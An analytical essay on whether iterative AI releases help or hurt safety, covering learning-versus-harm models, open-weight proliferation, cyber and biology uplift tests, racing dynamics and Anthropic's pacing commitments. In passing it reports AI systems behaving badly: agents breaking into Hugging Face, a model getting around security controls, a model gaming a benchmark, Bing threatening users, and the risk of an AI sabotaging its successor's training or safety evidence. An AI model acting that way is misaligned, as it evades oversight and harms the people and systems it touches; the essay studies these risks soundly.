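Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell studied a learner that can ask a mentor for help. They showed that, in general, such a learner must either keep asking at a steady rate or become almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by standard methods, and what is safe in one situation is also safe in similar ones, the learner can ask less and less often while coming close to the mentor's level of safety.

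This result partly supports both sides of the debate over iterative deployment. Developers can learn safely despite irreparable mistakes if they have a reliable source of warnings and if new systems resemble old ones closely enough. The second condition is the familiar premise that lessons from earlier systems apply to later ones. The first is harder to meet for very advanced AI, because nobody has yet operated such a system safely and gained the experience to act as the mentor. Laboratory research and restricted trials might give some of the same warnings, but those warnings would have to come before the irreparable mistake.

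### Lasting use and lasting danger

The economic models treat the use of a technology as irreversible. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, schools that can't give up a harmful AI tutor suffer damage every year, but their use of it doesn't make a disaster more likely or bring it forward. In Gans's model, AI is either harmful or not from the start, and adopting it reveals which without changing it. The harms in these models can be very large and permanent, but they don't change the odds of a later disaster, whereas critics of iterative deployment worry about releases that do.

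A release can do that even if people can easily stop using the product. A developer might withdraw the product after a week, when hardly anyone depends on it, and find that a thief has copied the model. Adoption was fully reversible here, so a planner using Gans's reversible model would recommend a wide release, even though the lasting danger comes from the release itself.

It is easy to see what such a danger would do to the reversible result. Take $\mu = 0.20$ again. Full adoption is worth 0.92, while waiting and adopting in the second period is worth 0.18. Now suppose that full adoption also leaves behind an expected loss of $c$ in the second period, which remains even if the planner withdraws AI. Adoption beats waiting only if

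$$0.92 - 0.9c > 0.18,$$

so $c$ must be less than about 0.82. A loss only slightly smaller than one period's full benefit is enough to reverse the conclusion, although people can still stop using the technology whenever they like.

Koh and Sanguanmoo come closer to modeling this kind of harm in a short extension. In it, a dangerous technology can become safe as people develop safeguards and institutions, but this may happen more slowly the further a company has scaled the technology up. Rapid scaling can therefore make later correction harder, which is part of what makes a harm risk-raising. They state that an adaptive speed limit is still the best robust policy, provided the regulator accounts for this effect when setting the cap. They don't estimate how large the effect is.

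In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models catastrophe directly. A laboratory divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI stronger and making it safe. Each month, running the current model carries some danger of catastrophe, and so does moving to a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers. A regulator wants to promise that the monthly danger will stay under a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival can't take the lead.

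It can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody knows how productive it is. In Li Gan's main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without safety knowledge. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as he assumes, no policy can keep both promises (the repeated 57 is a coincidence). If it is at least 69 per cent as productive, one policy that keeps both is to spend a year on safety research alone, then develop AI at the original pace and use the spare computing power for safety. At 69 per cent, the chance of catastrophe under this policy is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in his full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of service.

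These figures rest on judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and Li Gan doesn't treat them as estimates. Two of his results still matter here. First, delay doesn't automatically help. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing capability research enough to delay the final model by a year would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would spend longer living with dangerous models. (A complete pause at the start would lower it by 4.7 points, since the laboratory would have more computing power afterwards and pass through the dangerous stages faster.) Second, early safety research is worth much less if its lessons don't carry over. If half the knowledge is lost as models become more capable, the same policy works only if safety research is more productive than Li Gan assumes.

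In his model, no release creates a lasting danger. The monthly risk depends only on the AI system in use, the pace of development and the stock of safety knowledge, so a stolen copy of last year's system has no effect on it. The model can show how learning reduces the risk of catastrophe, but not whether that benefit outweighs the lasting dangers that releases create.

### How much added risk learning can offset

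A simple inequality puts the two halves together. It is only an illustration, and none of these economists proposed it. Suppose that a release would reduce the later risk of catastrophe by a share $L$ because of what people learn from it, and that lasting harm from the release would then raise the risk by a share $R$. Both are measured against withholding the system. The release reduces the risk overall only if

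$$(1-L)(1+R) < 1, \quad \text{which means} \quad R < \frac{L}{1-L}.$$

If learning from a release removes 20 per cent of the later risk ($L = 0.2$), lasting harm can increase the remaining risk by up to 25 per cent before the benefit disappears. The limit is higher than $L$ because the harm increases a risk that learning has already reduced. When $L$ is small, the two are almost equal. For a release that removes 5 per cent of the risk, the limit is about 5.3 per cent. At $L = 0.5$, the remaining risk can double before the benefit disappears.

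Small differences matter a great deal if developers repeat the process. Suppose each of ten releases has $L = 0.2$. If $R = 0.3$, every release raises the risk by 4 per cent, and after ten of them a small initial risk has grown by a factor of

$$(0.8 \times 1.3)^{10} \approx 1.48.$$

If $R = 0.2$, the factor is

$$(0.8 \times 1.2)^{10} \approx 0.66.$$

An initial risk of 2 per cent would rise to about 3 per cent in the first case and fall to about 1.3 per cent in the second. Developers would have learned equally well in both cases, and an observer could not easily tell from a single release which series it belonged to.

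If people learn from failures, $L$ is above zero, and if some permanent harm raises later risk, $R$ is above zero. But estimating their sizes requires evidence about what developers learn, how far dangerous capabilities spread and how rivals respond.

Using fixed averages for $L$ and $R$ hides some difficulties. Developers may learn the most obvious lessons first, so that $L$ shrinks with each release, while a stronger model may do more lasting harm when something goes wrong. Harms can also make each other worse, as Kasirzadeh argues. And it matters whether the harmful releases are the ones that teach. Suppose half of all releases remove 40 per cent of the risk and do no lasting harm, while the other half teach nothing and add 40 per cent. The averages are $L = 0.2$ and $R = 0.2$, which look favourable, but the average effect is

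$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 1.4 = 1,$$

so the expected gain from one release is zero. This could happen if the worst harms, such as an undetected theft, are also the ones that developers find out about last.

The inequality covers only the risk of catastrophe. A release might also cure diseases, make people richer, or do grave but self-contained harm. Someone could reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of catastrophe in exchange for large enough benefits. If a release raises the risk by 4 per cent, from 1 per cent to 1.04 per cent, it adds an expected loss of about 3.2 million lives, assuming the catastrophe would kill eight billion people. A release that saved more lives than that could still be worth making on a simple count of lives, although that count leaves out future generations and the fact that people would bear the risk without being asked.

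## Whether releases spread dangerous capabilities that cannot be recalled

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to people from whom nobody can take it back. It is probably the clearest candidate for a harm that raises later risk, because everyone who copied a dangerous model still has it when the next system arrives. But critics of a release have to show that the capability would spread sooner or further than if the model were withheld, and that the spread would persist despite any fix.

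Suppose a release lets 1,000 criminal groups attempt attacks they couldn't manage before, and a rival would have published an equally capable model four months later. The release then adds 4,000 group-months of danger. If no rival would have published one for five years, the same release adds 60,000.

A capability can spread permanently without creating a permanent danger if people repair the weaknesses it exploits, as Anthropic's partners have been doing with the flaws that Mythos Preview found. A developer can also train its own model to refuse dangerous requests, but this doesn't change the copies that other people have.

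### Published weights, imitation and theft

The simplest route is publication, since a developer can't recall published weights. Nor can it rely on the safeguards it built into them, because anyone with the weights can often train away the model's refusals, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models.)

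In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack networks or write exploits, which are programs or techniques that turn software flaws into working attacks. Moonshot has since published the model's weights, according to TechInformed.

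A developer can also imitate another company's model through distillation, which means training a new model on the existing model's answers. This requires only access to the answers, so even a closed release makes it possible. The original developer can ban the accounts used, but whatever the new model has learned is already in its weights. The imitation may be incomplete, since the new model can learn only from the answers the original gives. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind American models on exploits.

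Thieves can take a model even if its developer has withheld it. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but programmers were already building on them. A release therefore adds to this danger only if it makes theft easier, for instance by putting the weights on more computers.

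Copying leaves the original in place, so a developer may not know it has happened. To reverse it, someone would have to find and delete every copy and every model trained on one.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured the delay between closed and open-weight models in May 2026. For each day since 1 January, they took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. It rises to six if the open-weight model's estimated score must be strictly higher than the closed model's. An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Edwards and Emberson think their figures may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their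 developers tune them to the public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

AISI looked only at cyber security. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on that network as a closed model released nearly seven months before it.

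AISI concluded that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. That range understates V4-Pro's lag, because V4-Pro did worse on the network than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been at the frontier. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such networks.

Later measurements appear in another Epoch analysis, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

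| Estimate | Ability measured | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber security | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber security | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

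Raschka's two figures differ, although neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor the closed model it matched had changed, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. An average over months is therefore more informative than a figure from launch day. The longer lag in cyber security may partly reflect Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI placed about seven months ahead of the earlier trend.

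### What a lag says about causes

The lag between closed and open-weight models would look the same whether open-weight developers were copying what closed developers release or using similar methods with less money.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a useful case because its closest rival in cyber security, Mythos Preview, was never on general sale. ExploitBench tests whether a model can write exploits for the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent in CAISI's tests. Several months later, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Z.ai said it started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and trained it on longer and more varied tasks.

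If that is right, Z.ai nearly caught up with a restricted model without being able to collect its answers through ordinary accounts, which counts against the idea that release caused the catch-up. But nobody had independently verified the scores, and Z.ai has an interest in crediting its own work. It could also have learned from Anthropic's public models, or from the news that such a model was possible. Methods spread too, and an OpenAI model has itself made one research technique public.

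The time until a better open-weight model appears is a rough measure of how much releasing a model's weights helps attackers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in cyber security within about two months. If Moonshot would have released Kimi K3 even without GLM-5.2, Z.ai's release gave attackers only about two months of extra capability.

Every publisher can excuse its release by saying that others would publish anyway. Suppose five companies each have an equally dangerous model ready to publish. If the other four will publish, one company's decision makes no difference, yet attackers would get none of the models if all five held back. A company deciding alone has reason to consider the effect of its own release, but a government, or a group of companies negotiating an agreement, has to consider the effect of all five.

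### What access adds in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. The rest could use the internet but not AI.

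Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who worked without it. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with anything from a large reduction in success to an increase from 6.6 per cent to about 17 per cent. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is evidence against a very large effect, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

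The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In growing cells, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI group. A pooled analysis of the tasks, which the researchers added after the trial, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62 is also consistent with no benefit. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

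Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Their participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. They were also novices, who may not recognise a wrong answer. A trained biologist might get much more from the same model.

Models have improved since then. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that they now beat its baseline for PhD-level experts by up to 60 per cent on some open-ended questions, and are increasingly able to help during laboratory work. But the models in the trial also did well on written biology tests, which is a reason not to infer too much from answers to questions. Researchers have not yet published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

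Whatever help the trial's models gave can no longer be withdrawn. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's general index. GPT-5, which participants could use in the last weeks of the trial, scores 150.0. The index doesn't measure biology specifically, but the scores suggest that anyone can now download a model with about the same general ability as GPT-5.

### What access adds in cyber security

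In cyber security, a model can carry out much of an attack itself, so tests of the model reveal more about the danger than they do in biology. According to Mosk, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the test The Last Ones from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten. Within about four months, a downloadable model had an ability that only a restricted model had shown in April.

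UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone tells it to and gives it a way in. But the simulated network used in the test had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3 was also far less reliable than the best closed models, reaching step 17 on average compared with their 28.5. It never gained full control of the target program in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

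Later open-weight models are stronger, but tests disagree about how close they are to the frontier. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios. The model refused none and completed three, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In a separate test, the model had to find flaws planted in open-source code. Code it had memorised in training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined, so its scores on familiar software may overstate what it can do with unfamiliar software.

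Another firm, A Security, built new test websites that no model could have memorised. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws and GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent, matching or beating five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. When the testing company Vals compared a DeepSeek model with a restricted OpenAI one, DeepSeek completed 73 per cent of the goals and OpenAI's model 81 per cent. In the harder of two scenarios, DeepSeek scored 21 out of 31 and OpenAI's model 27. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. Open-weight models seem nearly level with closed ones on common kinds of attack and further behind on the hardest, but criminals who target badly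 maintained websites may not need the hardest kinds.

None of these tests measures whether criminals who have the models do more damage than they otherwise would. Researchers would have to compare criminals with and without access, and they have no practical way to recruit criminals for such a trial.

### The case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They think nonproliferation is unenforceable because many organisations know how to build capable models, governments and rich companies can afford to, and the cost keeps falling. Stopping all of them would take unprecedented international cooperation. Civilian nuclear programmes have been hard to police even though they need large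 plants that inspectors can visit.

They also argue that nonproliferation creates single points of failure, because everyone would depend on the same few companies' models. A society that relies on keeping a model secret is badly prepared for a leak. In their view, restrictions weaken defenses too, because defenders lose access to the tools and officials pay less attention to protecting what attackers would target.

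Some events of 2026 support them. Restricting Mythos Preview didn't stop Chinese companies from developing similar abilities. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company defended itself with open models because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable closed ones, according to Philip Rathle, an executive at the software company Neo4j. (He was speaking about another firm's experience, in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*.)

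But a restriction that will eventually fail can still be useful if it delays misuse long enough for others to respond. The objection about single points of failure is also stronger against a permanent monopoly than against a six-month restriction, provided people use those months to prepare for the restriction to end.

### What defenders did with the interval

The value of a delay depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose a new model can find a certain stock of flaws, and defenders with early access fix a share $f$ of the remaining ones each month. After $n$ months, the share still open to attackers is

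$$(1-f)^n.$$

If defenders fix 10 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, a six-month lead leaves 53 per cent open. At 30 per cent a month, it leaves 12 per cent. With a two-month lead, 49 per cent would stay open even at the faster rate. A shrinking lag between closed and open-weight models therefore leaves defenders with many more unfixed flaws.

Mosk studied what happened when Anthropic gave 13 large American firms early access to Mythos Preview. He compared the flaws they publicly disclosed with those disclosed by Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's rules bar from access. Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures, by about 36 a month each, and took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. Independent researchers who had worked only on these firms' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software,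 so those companies may have benefited too.

This is good evidence that defenders used the time. The size of the model's contribution is less certain, because Anthropic didn't choose the firms at random. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40 per cent, according to a summary of the paper that Mediafax reproduced. That comparison would understate the effect if some of the 26 were among the unnamed organisations that also had access.

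Mosk also found that the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds. The number of exploited flaws did not change, though. If disclosures more than double while that number stays constant, the share falls by more than half even if nobody prevents an attack. The finding answers the worry that publishing so many flaws would help attackers, but it doesn't show that attacks became rarer.

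Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the fixes, and open-weight models make installing them more urgent. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. So an attacker with a downloadable model can use a fix to find the flaw, and defenders keep their lead only until the fix is published.

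A wave of serious disclosures in October 2026, which some people called Black October, strained the specialists who respond to attacks. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took the strain as a sign that the system was working, because more people and money were going into repairs. The strain might equally mean that people are finding flaws faster than they can repair them.

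Six months is probably less useful in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but a vaccine needs trials and factories, and every firm that sells synthetic DNA would have to screen its orders.

### What would settle the dispute

Hong and colleagues compared people using AI with people who had only the internet. A developer deciding whether to release a model now would learn more by comparing it with the open-weight models that anyone can already download. A new trial could have three groups, one with the internet alone, one with the best open-weight model and one with the new model. The difference between the two AI groups would measure what the release adds at that moment. The trial would need about 350 people per group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 per cent success rate, which would make it roughly seven times as large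 as Hong and colleagues' trial.

Studying imitation would cost less. Researchers could train two copies of one open-weight model, giving only one of them a closed model's answers, and work out how many months of ordinary progress the answers saved. To learn whether the capability is still dangerous once it spreads, they could count how many computers still have a flaw on the day an open-weight model can first exploit it. If almost all of them have been patched by then, the restriction gave defenders enough time even though the capability spread. If most of them haven't, attackers have a lasting weapon, and a release that helped them get it months sooner took away time that defenders needed.

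## Whether releases speed up races and entrench power

A release can change what companies and governments do next even if it spreads no dangerous capability. A popular product may push rivals to hurry, and its developer can use the money and influence it brings to resist restrictions. These effects are risk-raising harms if they leave people with less time or power to apply the lessons of early systems.

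### Why rivals cut corners

A race is a competition in which each developer or state accepts more risk to avoid falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between $n$ teams to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random skill level $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so a less skilled team can win by choosing less safety. The winner's system works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

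A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ measures enmity. When $e$ is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $se$. But it wins only $1/n$ of the time, and in those cases it has added $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

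$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or full safety if this is above 1. With more teams, each one is less likely to be the winner whose shortcuts cause the disaster, but it gains just as much from taking them.

If everybody's skill is public, the most skilled team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead $\Delta$ over the second team. It can afford a safety level of only $\Delta/e$. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to take bigger risks and overtake. Here are the chances of disaster that the model's formulas give for $\mu = 2$:

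| What the teams know | Two teams, $e = 1$ | Five teams, $e = 1$ | Five teams, $e = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger. One exception is when skill matters much more than caution and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

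A public release can attract new teams, and it shows everyone how far the developer has got. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, both changes generally raise the risk. But a release could also reveal a lead so large that nobody thinks it worth racing to overtake, and they suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing technologies and discoveries. The model's percentages depend on invented inputs and aren't forecasts. The model also assumes that there is a single winner and that safety only slows a team down. No team in it learns from anybody's product, so it can be used to study the danger of a race but not to compare that danger with the benefit of what people learn from releases.

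### What happened after ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, other companies already had similar systems. Google had shown its LaMDA model in 2021 but had not opened it to the public. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because it feared starting a race.

About three weeks after the launch, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, and the next day Microsoft launched a new version of its search engine Bing, built on an OpenAI model. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google in an interview with The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". In one week in March, OpenAI released GPT-4, Anthropic released Claude and the Chinese company Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot.

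This is strong evidence that companies moved faster. It doesn't show that they lowered their safety standards, because a company can also hurry by moving staff from other projects. The evidence about standards is thinner and comes largely from leaks:

- In January 2023 The New York Times described a Google presentation that proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept when releasing AI. Google had also created a faster route through its internal reviews.
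- In April Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance team, had overruled a staff assessment that Bard wasn't ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited experimental launch.
- The same month The New York Times quoted an internal email from the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace, who thought it would be a fatal error to worry about things that the company could fix later.

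Soon after its release, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and told a reporter that it loved him. Narayanan and Kapoor note that its developers had evidently not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. Microsoft limited the length of conversations within days, so this particular failure was easy to reverse.

Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI worried that the release might speed up AI development and asked expert forecasters about the likely effect, according to its technical report. They expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months and publicised the model more quietly. OpenAI released it in March 2023 anyway. The forecast is weak evidence about what a delay would have achieved.

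ChatGPT very probably caused the rush at Google, since Google's managers were explicitly responding to it. We can't say how much sooner today's systems arrived as a result. Several companies had chatbots nearly ready, and The New York Times reported that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out partly because its executives feared a rival would release one first. If Google or Anthropic would otherwise have released a popular chatbot in mid-2023, ChatGPT brought the rush forward by perhaps six months.

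Whether such a change makes people less safe depends on what they would have done with the lost time. Suppose a release teaches developers as much about safety as five months of research would, but makes a dangerous system arrive eight months sooner. People then have three months' less preparation for that system than they would have had without the release. If the release makes the system arrive only two months sooner, they have three months' more preparation.

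Governments also need time to prepare, though. ChatGPT brought AI to the attention of heads of government, and in November 2023 Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety and set up the institute that became AISI. Governments might have acted much later if the technology had stayed in laboratories. This is the best argument that ChatGPT helped on balance, although dangerous systems will also arrive sooner, which takes away some of the time gained by starting earlier.

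### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that sorted AI capabilities into levels and set safeguards for each. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company pledged to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The pledge didn't depend on what other companies did.

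Anthropic dropped the pledge in a rewritten version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, the company describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others pressed on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

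The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says that it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. In an appendix, it promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
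- If all the relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it matches them.

These promises don't cover a close race against at least one careless competitor, which is the case that most worries critics of iterative deployment. The first promise resembles the leader's strategy in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a team can be only as careful as its lead allows. If every company made that promise and none was clearly ahead, it wouldn't require any of them to delay.

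Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

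Anthropic also argued that its original policy had done some good. The policy had pushed the company to build filters against biological and chemical weapons, which it activated in May 2025, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the original. So competition led companies to release faster in 2023, but it also led some of them to copy a rival's precautions.

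The press focused on the dropped pledge. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that its decision reflected "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. The Wall Street Journal wrote that the company had scaled back its commitments under competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz considered that description oversimplified but not wrong. He reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered any laboratory's safety commitments worthless.

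Anthropic's rewrite is the clearest documented case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because the company itself gives competition as a reason. But the weakened promise was about future models, and Anthropic said it would maintain or improve its existing safeguards. It was also responding to rivals that might train and deploy powerful systems, and those rivals would have existed even if nobody had released a chatbot. The case therefore doesn't show how much of the racing came from releases.

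The new policy also describes a risk-raising harm exactly, listing the danger that AI systems could carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For instance, an AI system used inside a laboratory might tamper with its successor's training or with the evidence about its successor's safety. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose systems could plausibly do this make a strong argument that they won't. A developer that believed only immediate catastrophes mattered would have no reason to include this category.

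### Attempts to slow down

Later in 2026 the leading companies began to argue for going slower. Employees called for restraint in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies should give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have.
2. Democratic governments and industry should together govern the pace of AI development.
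3. The United States should seek to coordinate with China on safety, while keeping its restrictions on exports.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already talked at a staff meeting about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that Altman later wrote that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. That month OpenAI delayed some training after one of its models got around security controls.

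The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue. They planned to continue the talks at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Stephen Wu, an investment manager, pointed out that the channel's usefulness depends on what the two governments count as an incident. Reporting a stolen model to a rival is very different from reporting an AI-enabled break-in.

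A hotline could still help prevent one kind of irreversible harm, a war started by accident. If an AI agent broke into Chinese infrastructure without anybody's instructions, American officials would need to explain quickly that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. But a hotline wouldn't slow either country's development of AI.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he proposed going further. The company put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap”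 on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic used the time to move dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 further transfers under way, and to set up isolated computers that make its models harder to steal. Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for part of the delay.

Amodei also promised an experimental 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant as a first step towards preventing AI systems from building better versions of themselves without human guidance. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay hours later, proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

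These steps show a leading company can slow down even while its rivals keep working. In February Anthropic said it couldn't promise to hold back unilaterally, but in November it held back anyway. However, the delays are short, and the company can end them whenever it likes. Two weeks is very little time if a harmful tendency takes months to appear.

The commitments have also proved hard to carry out. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the promise to admit evaluators but concluded that the companies weren't giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei agrees that voluntary measures can't ensure that everyone complies, and proposed a law covering risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improving AI and control over the pace of development. Anthropic had already promised a policy framework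 on pace by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree more deeply about whether a careful company should be at the front. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good safety practices to attract staff and customers. He asked candidates who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down, and he says those companies then became much more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that a leading company has more of this influence but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is pulling its rivals into a race to build AI faster as well as a race to the top, and that this is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

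Neither has measured the two effects. To settle the question, somebody would need to know how many months Anthropic's products have taken off its rivals' schedules, and how much its example has reduced the danger of what they build. Amodei's stories about recruitment suggest the good effect exists, but he runs the company whose strategy they support.

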